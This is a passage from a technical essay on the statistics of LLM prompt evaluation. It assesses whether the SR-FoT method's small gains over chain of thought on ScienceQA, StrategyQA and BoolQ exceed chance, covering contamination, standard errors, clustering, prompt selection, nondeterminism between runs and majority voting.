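A model that has seen a question and its answer in training can give the answer from memory. This would probably raise the accuracy of direct answers more than accuracy with chain of thought, since reasoning helps less when the model can already recall the answer. A small gain from chain of thought could therefore indicate exposure to the benchmark.

In the SR-FoT comparison, the StrategyQA questions are especially at risk of having been used to train the models, because all 2,290 come from the StrategyQA training set. Anyone who trains a model on StrategyQA is likely to use these questions. BoolQ and ScienceQA also have public training sets, but Wan and colleagues scored the BoolQ development set and the ScienceQA test set, which developers normally keep out of training. Training on the BoolQ and ScienceQA training sets could still teach a model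 the format and the kind of answer to expect.

At least one well-known model, Google's Flan-T5, had StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) in its instruction training, as Hebenstreit et al. (2024) point out in *A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models*. Flan-T5 did about as well as GPT-4, a much stronger model, on CommonsenseQA, but it answered only 62% of StrategyQA questions correctly, against 85% for GPT-4. The researchers could not explain why the training had helped so much less on StrategyQA.

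Direct prompting was among the best methods for Flan-T5, as one would expect if the model had memorized answers. But this result combines six datasets, and Flan-T5 was trained on only two of them. The result could also mean that the model is poor at long written reasoning.

The SR-FoT paper reports no check for benchmark questions in the training data of the three models it compares, but dates allow a rough test of whether exposure explains the differences in their direct answers. According to Rudyk and colleagues, the training data of GPT-3.5-turbo end in September 2021, after BoolQ and StrategyQA were published but before ScienceQA was. DeepSeek-V2 and Qwen1.5 came out after all three benchmarks. If exposure were the main reason for their better direct answers, GPT-3.5-turbo should be furthest behind on ScienceQA. Its gap to the best model is smallest there, at 1.5 points, compared with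 7.5 on StrategyQA and 6.9 on BoolQ.

This is weak evidence against exposure, since the school questions may have been online earlier and OpenAI may have added newer material during instruction training. A proper test would use questions written after the models were trained. Rudyk and colleagues tried something similar by choosing models whose training data ended before their benchmark appeared in February 2024. They still could not rule out exposure, because the benchmark's functions came from public code.

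Exposure affects comparisons between models more than comparisons between prompts on one model, as Hebenstreit et al. also argue. If DeepSeek-V2 had memorised some StrategyQA answers, it could use them with both chain of thought and SR-FoT, which shows it the original question in four of the five calls. The two prompts might not benefit equally, but memorisation would affect SR-FoT's lead less than it would affect the gap between DeepSeek-V2 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

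### The same prompts on more models

Three models are too few to separate these explanations. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues tested 14, and their StrategyQA results show how much the gain from chain of thought can vary between models. The table lists the models in order of direct accuracy, with accuracies in percent and gains in percentage points. The first three columns of figures come from prompts without worked examples, and the last from prompts with six.

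| Underlying model | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Gain | Gain with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 31.2 | 39.5 | 8.3 | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 54.8 | 63.2 | 8.4 | 13.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.8 | 66.1 | 10.3 | −1.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.0 | 73.4 | 8.4 | not tested |
| Phi-3 Small | 66.0 | 72.3 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 66.4 | 73.7 | 7.3 | 3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6 | 73.7 | 5.1 | 8.6 |
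| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.4 | 74.0 | 2.6 | not tested |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 75.2 | 72.5 | −2.7 | −3.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.3 | 80.1 | 3.8 | not tested |
| Qwen 2 72B | 76.9 | 81.7 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.8 | 85.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5 | 82.2 | −2.3 | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 84.5 | −1.0 | not tested |

Without examples, the average gain is 4.3 points. It is 7.7 points for the seven models that scored below 70% when answering directly and 1.0 for the other seven. Across the five commonsense datasets in the study, average accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 75.7%, and nearly all of that rise came from StrategyQA. Sprague and colleagues note that StrategyQA was built to reward breaking a question into steps, but that the steps are easy, which limits the benefit.

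Comparing gains on StrategyQA can make weaker models seem to benefit more from reasoning than they do, because direct accuracy both defines which models are weak and is subtracted to calculate the gain. Anything that lowers a model's direct accuracy, including chance, makes the model look weaker and its gain look larger.

The scoring program could find no answer in 11.7% of Gemma's direct replies, but in only 0.3% of its chain-of-thought replies. Among the replies with a readable answer, Gemma was right 75.2% of the time when answering directly and 73.9% with chain of thought, so its 7.3-point gain disappears. For Llama 2, the program found an answer in every direct reply, yet its accuracy of 31.2% is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than weak reasoning must have lowered the score.

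The same problem affects the harder part of the ARC school science questions, the study's closest dataset to ScienceQA. The program found no answer in about a tenth of the direct replies from GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2 7B. If we count only readable replies, the models gain about 1.5 and 0.2 points respectively. If we count all replies, they seem to gain 10.7 and 8.6 points, far more than any other model.

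One way to avoid this problem is to measure a model's strength with one prompt and its gain with another. The last column of the StrategyQA table, which covers prompts with examples, allows this. Among the models tested that way, the six with direct accuracies below 70% gained an average of 9.2 points, or 5.6 excluding Llama 2, while the four stronger models lost an average of 0.1 points. Weaker models therefore probably do gain more on StrategyQA, though individual models can differ widely from this pattern. Mistral had the largest gain without examples but a small loss with them, so whether a model gains or loses can depend on the rest of the prompt.

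Ariel and colleagues used the same precaution with 29 models and found that the pattern also depends on the baseline. On GSM8K, the gain from chain of thought fell by 0.32 points for each additional point of direct accuracy when they asked for a direct answer, but rose by 0.34 points when they forced one. On competition mathematics, it rose with both baselines, by 0.03 and 1.07 points respectively.

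Hebenstreit et al. also found large differences between models, using 33 questions from each of six datasets, including StrategyQA. They compared nine reasoning prompts with a direct prompt that contained only the question and options. The reasoning prompts included "Let's think step by step" and a longer version that also mentions making sure the answer is right. They scored the replies with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement with the answer key and 1 for perfect agreement.

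| Underlying model | Direct | "Think step by step" | Longer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Flan-T5 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| davinci-003 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| davinci-002 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Command-XL | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

Here GPT-4, the strongest model, and Command-XL, the weakest, were among those that gained most. The position of the prompt also mattered. With davinci-002, an early OpenAI model, alpha was 0.53 when the longer version came after the question and 0.33 when it came before. With only 198 questions per model and prompt, the uncertainty is typically about ±0.08, so many of the smaller differences mean little.

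On StrategyQA, average alpha across the six models was 0.24 for direct prompting, 0.46 for "Let's think step by step" and 0.42 for a prompt that first had the model rephrase the question. Hebenstreit et al. suggest that rephrasing helps because many StrategyQA questions are ambiguous. SR-FoT also begins by having the model explain the question, so this step could account for part of its benefit on StrategyQA.

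Later studies, several of which Ariel and colleagues list in their survey of published claims, mostly report smaller gains from reasoning prompts on newer models, with exceptions. In 2025, Meincke and colleagues at the Wharton School found that chain-of-thought prompts helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, but had a negligible effect on models trained specifically to reason. Cheng and colleagues found that giving strong models such as Qwen2.5 worked examples of reasoning did not improve results beyond simply asking them to reason. Khan reported that a more constrained chain-of-thought prompt helped GPT-4o but did worse than an ordinary one with GPT-5.

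For many recent models, the useful comparison is between reasoning mode on and off, and the gain from turning it on also varies. Preet and colleagues (2026) measured gains of 2.1 to 12.7 points, while other prompting techniques made little difference. A prompt's gain with GPT-3.5-turbo or DeepSeek-V2 is therefore a poor guide to its gain with current models.

### What agreement across models proves

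SR-FoT scored higher than chain of thought in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. If the two methods were equally good and the nine results were independent, the probability of SR-FoT scoring higher in all nine would be (1/2)⁹, or 1 in 512. This is called a sign test because it uses only the direction of each difference, not its size.

However, the nine results are not independent coin tosses, because all three models answered the same questions. If the ScienceQA set happens to contain many questions that suit SR-FoT, all three ScienceQA results benefit. If the models always agreed on which method wins on a benchmark, there would be only three independent tosses, and SR-FoT would win them all by chance with a probability of 1 in 8. The gains differ enough between models that the effective number of independent tosses is probably between three and nine.

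All three models were also given the same prompts, so an especially clear worked example for BoolQ in the SR-FoT prompts, or a poor one in the chain-of-thought prompts, would affect all of their results. The same researchers designed SR-FoT, wrote or chose the prompts for the other methods, and decided when the prompts were good enough. Researchers tend to spend more time improving their own method, and they are more likely to publish a comparison in which it always does best. Testing a fourth model with the same prompts would not remove any of these influences on the results.

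The agreement still makes it unlikely that SR-FoT's lead depends on a peculiarity of one model, such as an answer format that only GPT-3.5-turbo gets wrong. The set-up also doesn't automatically favour methods that produce more text, since chain of thought beat the direct answer in only four of the nine combinations and lost in four.

Fleischer, Berchansky and colleagues (2025), in *SQuARE*, report a similar comparison with less consistent results. Their prompt has the model pose and answer three questions of its own before it answers the original one, all in a single reply. They tested it with two small Llama models and GPT-4o on three sets of open-ended questions, supplying Wikipedia text for each question. It beat chain of thought in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, tied in one and lost in one. Excluding the tie, it won seven of eight, and a fair coin would land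 heads at least seven times in eight tosses about 3.5% of the time.

The only two results where the method did not win came from GPT-4o, and Fleischer and colleagues conclude that the method is especially useful for smaller models. But GPT-4o also had one of the larger gains, 4.0 points on TriviaQA (a set of trivia questions), compared with 1.0 and 2.0 for the Llama models. With only 200 questions per dataset, the smallest Llama gain amounts to two answers. GPT-4o's accuracies on TriviaQA and HotpotQA are not multiples of half a point, so they are inconsistent with 200 questions, though all are consistent with 150.

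Agreement between independent teams is stronger evidence because they write different prompts and choose different questions. For example, across the 110 papers that Sprague and colleagues reviewed, chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Publication may have inflated these averages, but Sprague and colleagues also found large gains on mathematical and symbolic tasks in their own tests of 14 models. SR-FoT would need comparable tests by other teams, which the review doesn't provide because it excluded methods that use several model calls.

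Compared with chain of thought, SR-FoT adds a syllogism, an explanation of the question, several separate calls, more worked examples and limits on what the model sees in each call. All nine comparisons change these together, so even a perfectly reliable gain wouldn't show which of them caused it.

The tests that remove parts of the method are more informative and suggest that the syllogism does not explain the whole gain. Without the major premise, DeepSeek-V2 still scored 2.3 points above chain of thought on ScienceQA, compared with 3.2 for the full method. With accuracies calculated from the subject and grade figures, the gains are about 1.1 and 2.2 points. Either way, at least half of the gain doesn't seem to need the major premise.

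Wan and colleagues ran these tests only with DeepSeek-V2, the model with the largest gain on ScienceQA. GPT-3.5-turbo gained just 0.5 points there, and its gains on the other benchmarks may have come from different parts of the method. Researchers could test whether syllogisms help in general by giving all three models another five-call prompt that also explains the question and limits what each call contains, but asks for ordinary reasoning instead of premises.

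## Chance variation between questions and between runs

On ScienceQA with GPT-3.5-turbo, SR-FoT scored 0.5 points above chain of thought, or about 11 more correct answers out of 2,224. The gain would have been slightly different with other science questions, or in a second run on the same ones. Before looking for the cause of a gain, we need to know how large a difference chance alone could produce.

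### Two sources of chance

A benchmark's questions are only some of the many that could have been written, and they may happen to suit one method. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore treats them as random draws from an imaginary, unlimited supply. The replies are also partly random. A model may answer a question correctly in seven runs out of ten, but a single run shows only one outcome. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the variation from questions data noise and the variation from replies prediction noise.

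Whether both kinds of variation matter depends on the claim. If the claim is that SR-FoT beats chain of thought on these 2,224 questions, only the replies are uncertain, and researchers could resolve that uncertainty by running both methods many times. This claim is the right one for a fixed list, such as a driving theory test with published questions. If the claim is that SR-FoT is a better way of answering science questions, the choice of questions also matters, and rerunning the methods doesn't remove that uncertainty. Wang gives the example of two models that answer 50 and 52 of the same 100 true-or-false questions correctly. Even if their answers never change, another 100 questions could easily reverse their ranking.

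Papers on prompting usually make the general claim, for which the usual standard error from a single run already covers variation both between questions and between runs. In Miller's example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread uniformly between 0 and 1 across the questions. The variance between questions is then 1/12, and the average variance between replies to the same question is 1/6, which add up to 1/4. In a single run, about half the answers score 1 and the rest score 0, so the variance of the scores is 0.5 × 0.5, which is also 1/4. The scores therefore already include the variation between replies, and adding the spread between repeated runs would count it twice.

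The opposite mistake is to use the spread between runs as the only error bar. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, for doing this, because that spread leaves out question noise.

Most benchmarks exist in only one version, so it is hard to observe directly how much scores depend on which questions were chosen. *DERELAB* (2026) is an exception because a program generates its questions. It tested eight models on 20 separately generated sets and found no significant differences between the sets for any model. This makes it less likely that large differences between models come from the choice of questions, but the sets came from the same generator at its easiest level. Questions written by people vary more, and detecting a gain of one point requires much finer measurement.

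### The standard error of an accuracy

Count each correct answer as 1 and each wrong one as 0, and let *p* be the accuracy. A correct answer lies 1 − *p* above the average and a wrong one lies *p* below it. The average squared distance, or variance, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). Averaging *n* independent scores divides the variance by *n*, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

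standard error of an accuracy = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

SR-FoT scored 87.4% on 2,224 ScienceQA questions with GPT-3.5-turbo, so the standard error is √(0.874 × 0.126/2,224), or 0.7 points. An accuracy of 80% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured accuracy, which gives 86.0% to 88.8% for SR-FoT. Chain of thought's accuracy of 86.9% lies inside that interval. But this comparison is a crude test, because it ignores that both methods answered the same questions.

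### The standard error of a gain

A hard question is usually hard for both methods, and that shared difficulty cancels out when we compare them question by question. For each question, we subtract chain of thought's score from SR-FoT's, which gives 1 if only SR-FoT is right, −1 if only chain of thought is right, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong.

Let *D* be the share of questions on which exactly one method is right, and *d* the gain. The squared difference is 1 on those questions and 0 on all others, so its average is *D*. The variance is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, or *D* − *d*². Hence:

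standard error of a gain = √((*D* − *d*²)/*n*)

If *D* were 10% on ScienceQA, the standard error would be about 0.67 points. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of questions would give 1.0 points for GPT-3.5-turbo. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

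Wan and colleagues don't publish *D*, and it can't be calculated from the accuracies. The table therefore shows the standard error of each SR-FoT gain over chain of thought if *D* is 10%, and the largest *D* at which the gain would still exceed 1.96 standard errors. A gain smaller than 1.96 standard errors is "within chance", meaning that two equally good methods would have more than a 5% chance of differing by at least that amount.

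| Underlying model | Benchmark | Gain (points) | Standard error if *D* is 10% | Beyond chance if *D* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | ScienceQA | 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.4% |
| | StrategyQA | 0.8 | 0.66 | 3.8% |
| | BoolQ | 2.3 | 0.55 | any possible value |
| DeepSeek-V2 | ScienceQA | 3.2 | 0.67 | any possible value |
| | StrategyQA | 1.4 | 0.66 | 11.7% |
| | BoolQ | 1.3 | 0.55 | 14.4% |
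| Qwen1.5-32B-Chat | ScienceQA | 1.6 | 0.67 | 14.8% |
| | StrategyQA | 0.9 | 0.66 | 4.8% |
| | BoolQ | 1.6 | 0.55 | 21.8% |

If *D* is 5% or 10%, the gains of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 points are within chance variation and the other six are larger than chance would explain. At 15%, only three gains are larger than chance would explain: 3.2 points on ScienceQA with DeepSeek-V2, and 2.3 and 1.6 points on BoolQ with GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen. For the two largest gains, this holds whatever *D* is, because *D* can't exceed the sum of the two methods' error rates. It would also hold for the ScienceQA gain if that gain were only 2.2 points, as the subject and grade figures suggest.

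If the two methods' mistakes were unrelated, *D* would be between 14% and 31%, depending on the model and benchmark. It should be lower, since the same model is answering the same questions. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the standard error of a difference is usually close to that of a single accuracy. This implies a *D* of about *p*(1 − *p*), or 6% to 16% across the nine comparisons, and the conclusion about each gain is then the same as at 10%. However, Wang's pairs were different models, and the results of two prompts on one model may agree more often, which would strengthen the evidence for the gains.

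The same calculation applies to other results in the SR-FoT paper. Chain of thought's four small losses to the direct answer could all be due to chance unless *D* is below 1.5%, so DeepSeek-V2's loss of 0.5 points on StrategyQA may need no other explanation. Some of the tests that changed parts of SR-FoT are also inconclusive. Letting the fourth call see the original question lowered the StrategyQA score by 0.5 points, which is weak evidence that extra information distracts the model. Removing the major premise lowered the ScienceQA score by 0.9 points, but if *D* is 10%, a difference there has to reach 1.3 points to be distinguishable from chance.

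### Counting the disagreements

McNemar's test uses the same information more directly. It ignores the questions on which the methods agree and treats each of the others as a fair coin toss. If *D* is 10%, the methods disagree on about 223 ScienceQA questions. With DeepSeek-V2, SR-FoT alone would be right on about 147 of them and chain of thought alone on 76. Fair coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about twice in a million tries. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the split would be about 117 to 106, and coin tosses would produce one at least that uneven about half the time.

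Readers can run this test if a paper gives the two counts. *FutureBench* (2026), which tests how models handle passages that conflict with what they learned in training, gives them for its comparison of four prompts on 902 questions. If the SR-FoT table had included both counts for each comparison, readers would not have to guess *D*.

*Latent Cache Flow* (2026), a paper on passing information between models without text, shows how the size of the test set affects whether a gain is significant. One version of its method beat an older one by 1.8 points on 500 questions and by 2.1 points on 1,150, but neither gain was significant. A gain of 2.6 points on 5,632 questions was significant at the 0.1% level.

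A gain within the range of chance may still be real, because a test set can be too small to detect it. Suppose SR-FoT's true advantage on StrategyQA with DeepSeek-V2 is the 1.4 points that Wan and colleagues measured, and *D* is 10%. A repeat with new questions would then give a significant result only about 56% of the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Kotawala applied this stricter standard to the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 questions, and found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models did not meet it. Three of the nine SR-FoT gains would meet it if *D* is 10%, and the same three remain beyond chance if *D* is 15%.

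The same calculation can show how many questions a study needs to detect a given gain. In Miller's example, detecting a true difference of 3 points 80% of the time takes about 970 questions, assuming no reply noise and a moderate correlation between the two sets of scores. With *D* at 10%, detecting SR-FoT's average gain of 1.5 points over chain of thought takes about 3,500 questions, slightly more than the BoolQ development set contains. Detecting a 1-point gain takes about 7,800.

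### The dispute over small test sets

The multiplier of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, or bell curve. The average of many independent scores follows this curve closely, by the central limit theorem, but researchers disagree about how many scores are enough. Miller recommends the approximation for evaluations with many questions, and Wang accepts it above about 100. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, 2025) advise against it below a few hundred.

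Bowyer and colleagues simulated thousands of test sets with known true accuracies. The usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The failure is clearest when a model gets every question right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, so the interval contains only 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

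Bowyer and colleagues drew the true accuracies in their simulation evenly from 0% to 100%, so many were near the extremes, where the approximation behind the usual interval is worst. Away from the extremes, the choice of interval matters less. For 80 correct answers out of 100, the usual interval is 72% to 88% and the Wilson interval is 71% to 87%. Bowyer and colleagues agree that the approximation works with thousands of questions, so the dispute does not affect the main SR-FoT results.

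The choice between the normal approximation and the exact calculation matters for the breakdown by subject. On about 125 social-science questions, DeepSeek-V2 got five more right with chain of thought than with a direct answer. In the most favourable case, chain of thought got every question right that the direct answer did, so the disagreements split five to nil. The normal approximation puts the probability of such a lopsided result at about 2%. The exact probability is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6%, the same as the chance of five coin tosses all landing the same way.

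Even large question sets can produce borderline results. Kotawala found a 0.46-point gap between two models on 10,042 questions. The approximate test gave a probability of 4.9% and the exact test gave 5.4%. The strength of evidence is practically the same, but a strict 5% cutoff would count only the first result as significant.

### Questions that resemble one another

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. Questions that share a passage or a wording are less independent, because a method that succeeds on one is likely to succeed on the others. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. In the extreme case, where every question in a cluster has the same result, the cluster gives only as much information as one question.

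The clustered standard error corrects for this. To calculate it, we subtract the average gain from each question's difference between the two methods and add up the results within each cluster. We then square these totals, add the squares, take the square root of the sum, and divide by *n*. The result is about the same as the uncorrected standard error if wins and losses are unrelated within clusters, but larger if they tend to go together, because the cluster totals are then larger.

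The correction can be large. Miller compared both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What the questions in a cluster share | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | A passage | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | A passage | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | The same problem in different languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP has about 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only three or four, which probably explains much of the contrast between them. When Kotawala treated the 14 subjects in MMLU-Pro as clusters, the benchmark was too small to resolve six of the nine neighbouring gaps, up from four.

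ScienceQA questions can share a wording such as "Which word does not rhyme?" and differ only in their options. If SR-FoT's major premise about vowels helps with one of these, it probably helps with others, so a few common wordings could account for much of a gain.

The average of 2.3 items per wording (21,208 items for 9,122 wordings) may understate the problem, because large clusters raise the standard error far more than small ones. If 1,000 of the 2,224 questions in the SR-FoT comparison came from 20 wordings with 50 questions each, and all the others were unique, the average would be fewer than two questions per wording. But a correlation of only 0.1 within clusters would then raise the standard error by 79%, from 0.67 to about 1.2 points. DeepSeek-V2's 3.2-point gain would still be beyond chance, but Qwen's 1.6-point gain and DeepSeek-V2's recalculated 2.2-point gain would not.

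These cluster sizes are invented, and the random split of ScienceQA into three parts leaves fewer repeats in the test set than in the whole benchmark. Anyone with the saved replies could group the questions by wording and calculate the real figure. The problem is probably smaller on BoolQ, where each question comes from a separate search query.

### Choosing the best of several prompts

The standard error also assumes that the researchers decided what to compare before they saw the results. If they try several prompts on the test questions and report the best, they are partly selecting for luck.

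Suppose ten versions of a prompt are equally good, and any two of them disagree on 10% of the 2,224 ScienceQA questions. The highest-scoring of the ten will score about 0.7 points above their true accuracy on average, and the highest-scoring of five about 0.55 points above. These differences are as large as some of the gains in the SR-FoT table. A single prompt that is no better than the baseline has a 2.5% chance of appearing significantly better. With ten such prompts, the chance that at least one appears significantly better is about 14%.

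Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions, such as ScienceQA's validation set, and reporting its accuracy on another. The same applies to settings such as temperature. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) recommends using the best temperature for each model, which is fair only if researchers don't pick it on the questions they report.

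Reporting many comparisons creates a similar problem, since some will look significant by chance. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. For the nine SR-FoT gains over chain of thought, this increases the required gain from 1.96 to 2.77 standard errors, and with *D* at 10% only three of them reach it. This strict test suits readers who want to rely on each gain separately. It doesn't cancel the evidence from all nine gains being in the same direction. *FutureBench* instead names one comparison as its primary test and labels the rest exploratory.

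A correction for multiple comparisons works only if readers know how many comparisons the researchers made. A table shows the methods and models the researchers chose to report and omits the prompt drafts they discarded.

### How much repeated runs differ

Replies still vary between runs at a temperature of zero, even though the model then always takes the most probable token. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with the temperature at zero and the random seed fixed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the more stable models, gave the same answer in all ten runs on 96% of the questions in one task but only 63% in another.

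Rounding is one cause of variation between runs. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order depends on the type and number of processors and on how many requests they handle together. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show a reply in which the model's next word was "know" with a probability of 49.75%, ahead of "have" with 43.91%. In another run, "have" came out barely ahead, and the replies differed from that word on. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that such shifts in probability are significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible for those near 0 or 1.

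Yuan and colleagues ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of the common 16-bit format removed nearly all the variation in output between combinations. Atil and colleagues got identical output across runs of a small Llama model on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations. This suggests that the variation in commercial services comes partly from the way providers combine requests, which users can't control.

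Other studies measured variation at ordinary settings. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine reasoning models with 20 random seeds each. *ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) ran ten prompting and search strategies 30 times each with GPT-4.1 Nano.

| Study | What differed between runs | Test questions | Measured spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues | Nothing (temperature 0) | 100 to 282 per task | Up to 15 points between lowest and highest |
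| Yuan and colleagues | Hardware and batch size (temperature 0) | 500, competition mathematics | Standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.6 points |
| Yuan and colleagues | Hardware and batch size (temperature 0) | 30, harder competition mathematics | Standard deviation of 1.7 to 9.2 points |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | Random seed (temperature 0.8) | 30 and 40, competition mathematics | Reported standard deviation of 5 to 15 points |
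| Potatmitis and colleagues | Nothing | HotpotQA | Best strategy beat its nearest rival in 77% of paired runs |

Most of the large figures come from very small test sets. On 30 questions, a single answer changes the score by 3.3 points. It is doubtful, though, that the 15 points at the top of Hochlehnert and colleagues' range is a standard deviation. If the replies to different questions vary independently, the standard deviation on 30 questions can't exceed √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, so the 15 points may be the difference between the lowest and highest runs. This doesn't affect their main conclusion, which is that the improvements reported for several recent training methods on the 30-question set were no larger than the variation between runs of the original model.

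Random variation between runs shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of questions. The two ordinary instruction-trained models in Yuan and colleagues' study had standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.9 points on 500 questions, which correspond to about 0.4 points on 2,224. A gain is the difference between two runs, so its standard deviation would be about 0.6 points. SR-FoT's gains may vary less, because models switch between right and wrong answers on more questions in competition mathematics, which Yuan and colleagues tested, than in school science. Rerunning both methods could still plausibly erase or double the 0.5-point gain with GPT-3.5-turbo, but it is very unlikely to erase the 3.2-point gain with DeepSeek-V2.

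Studies disagree about how much a low temperature helps. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, describes a large reduction in variance, with the remaining variation confined to questions on which the model is nearly undecided. Potatmitis and colleagues found about as much spread at temperature zero as at 0.7. Both findings may be right for their own tasks, because many of the strategies Potatmitis and colleagues tested use a long series of calls, where one early change can alter everything that follows. When Ariel and colleagues raised the temperature from zero to 0.7 for five models on MATH-500, the gains from chain of thought changed by less than a point.

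Lowering the temperature also doesn't make a result better evidence about a method. Miller shows this with true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. This removes reply noise but triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total stays the same. Wang found the same pattern on a code-reasoning benchmark, where question noise dominated at temperature 0.2 and reply noise at 0.8, with a similar total. A rerun of the single-round SR-FoT comparison with GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen, at temperature 0.2, might therefore give nearly the same accuracies but provide little evidence of how the methods would do on other questions.

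Averaging scores over several runs measures a method's accuracy more precisely. In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, averaging two replies per question cuts the variance of an accuracy by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. More replies can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest is question noise. Averaging often helps more when two models are compared on the same questions, because pairing removes much of the question noise and leaves mostly reply noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models with accuracies around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant in an unpaired test, and by 8 in a paired one. With both pairing and averaging, 2 to 4 points are enough. Voting over the replies is different from averaging their scores, because it produces a new method with its own accuracy.

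### What the error bars leave out

A standard error describes the results of one prompt. Another wording of the same instruction could give a different gain, and scoring more questions would not reveal this. Ariel and colleagues, who averaged over 24 templates, estimate that differences between templates caused only 1% to 5% of the variation in gains between models, depending on the benchmark. But those gains differed by tens of points between models, so even 1% of the variation can amount to a few points for a single model. The SR-FoT comparison used one set of prompts per method, so the calculated error of about 0.67 points does not account for differences in wording.

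The model can also change while keeping its name. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51% between March and June 2023. GPT-3.5-turbo also had several versions. If researchers test one method before an update and another after it, the measured gain includes the effect of the update. There is no sign that this happened with SR-FoT, but only the dates of the runs or an exact version name could rule it out. Alternating the methods question by question would prevent this problem, because any update would then affect both.

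Training is another source of chance variation. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measures it with 7-billion-parameter models that differ only in the random seed of their training. A comparison of two prompts on one finished model holds training constant, so its standard error is right for that model. But the comparison doesn't show whether the same prompt would help a model retrained from scratch or the developer's next version.

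## What taking many samples and voting adds

In the SR-FoT table, voting over ten runs raises accuracy by up to 3.6 points with the same models and prompts. A method that uses voting can therefore score higher than one that uses a single answer, even if its prompt is no better.

### Three meanings of "multi-round"

In the SR-FoT table, "multi-round" means these repeated runs and the vote. The runs are independent because none has access to another's output.

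Other papers use the word for successive stages of a single answer. SR-FoT's five calls are such stages, although Wan and colleagues class SR-FoT as single-round. *Ask Me Anything* (Arora, Narayan and colleagues, 2022) describes a two-stage chain in which the model turns a claim such as "John went to the park" into a question and then answers it.

"Multi-round" can also mean a debate, in which several instances of a model respond to one another before they decide. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three instances discussed each question for several rounds and then voted, with a further round after a tie. The calculations below assume independent answers, so they don't apply to debates, where the instances influence one another.

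### What a vote does on a yes/no question

Let *p* be the probability that one sample answers a particular question correctly. With three samples, the majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). These add up to 3*p*² − 2*p*³. If *p* is 0.7, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If *p* is 0.2, it is right 10.4% of the time.

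Taking more samples moves each figure further in the direction it has already moved. Voting picks the answer the model gives more often, so a vote over very many samples is almost always right when *p* is above one half and almost always wrong when *p* is below it. When *p* is exactly one half, voting makes no difference.

Suppose a benchmark has three kinds of question, with *p* equal to 0.95 for 70% of the questions, 0.7 for 20% and 0.2 for 10%. The table shows the accuracy for each kind and overall, in percent.

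| Questions | 1 sample | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes | 11 votes | Very many votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% with *p* = 0.95 | 95.0 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100 |
| 20% with *p* = 0.7 | 70.0 | 78.4 | 83.7 | 90.1 | 92.2 | 100 |
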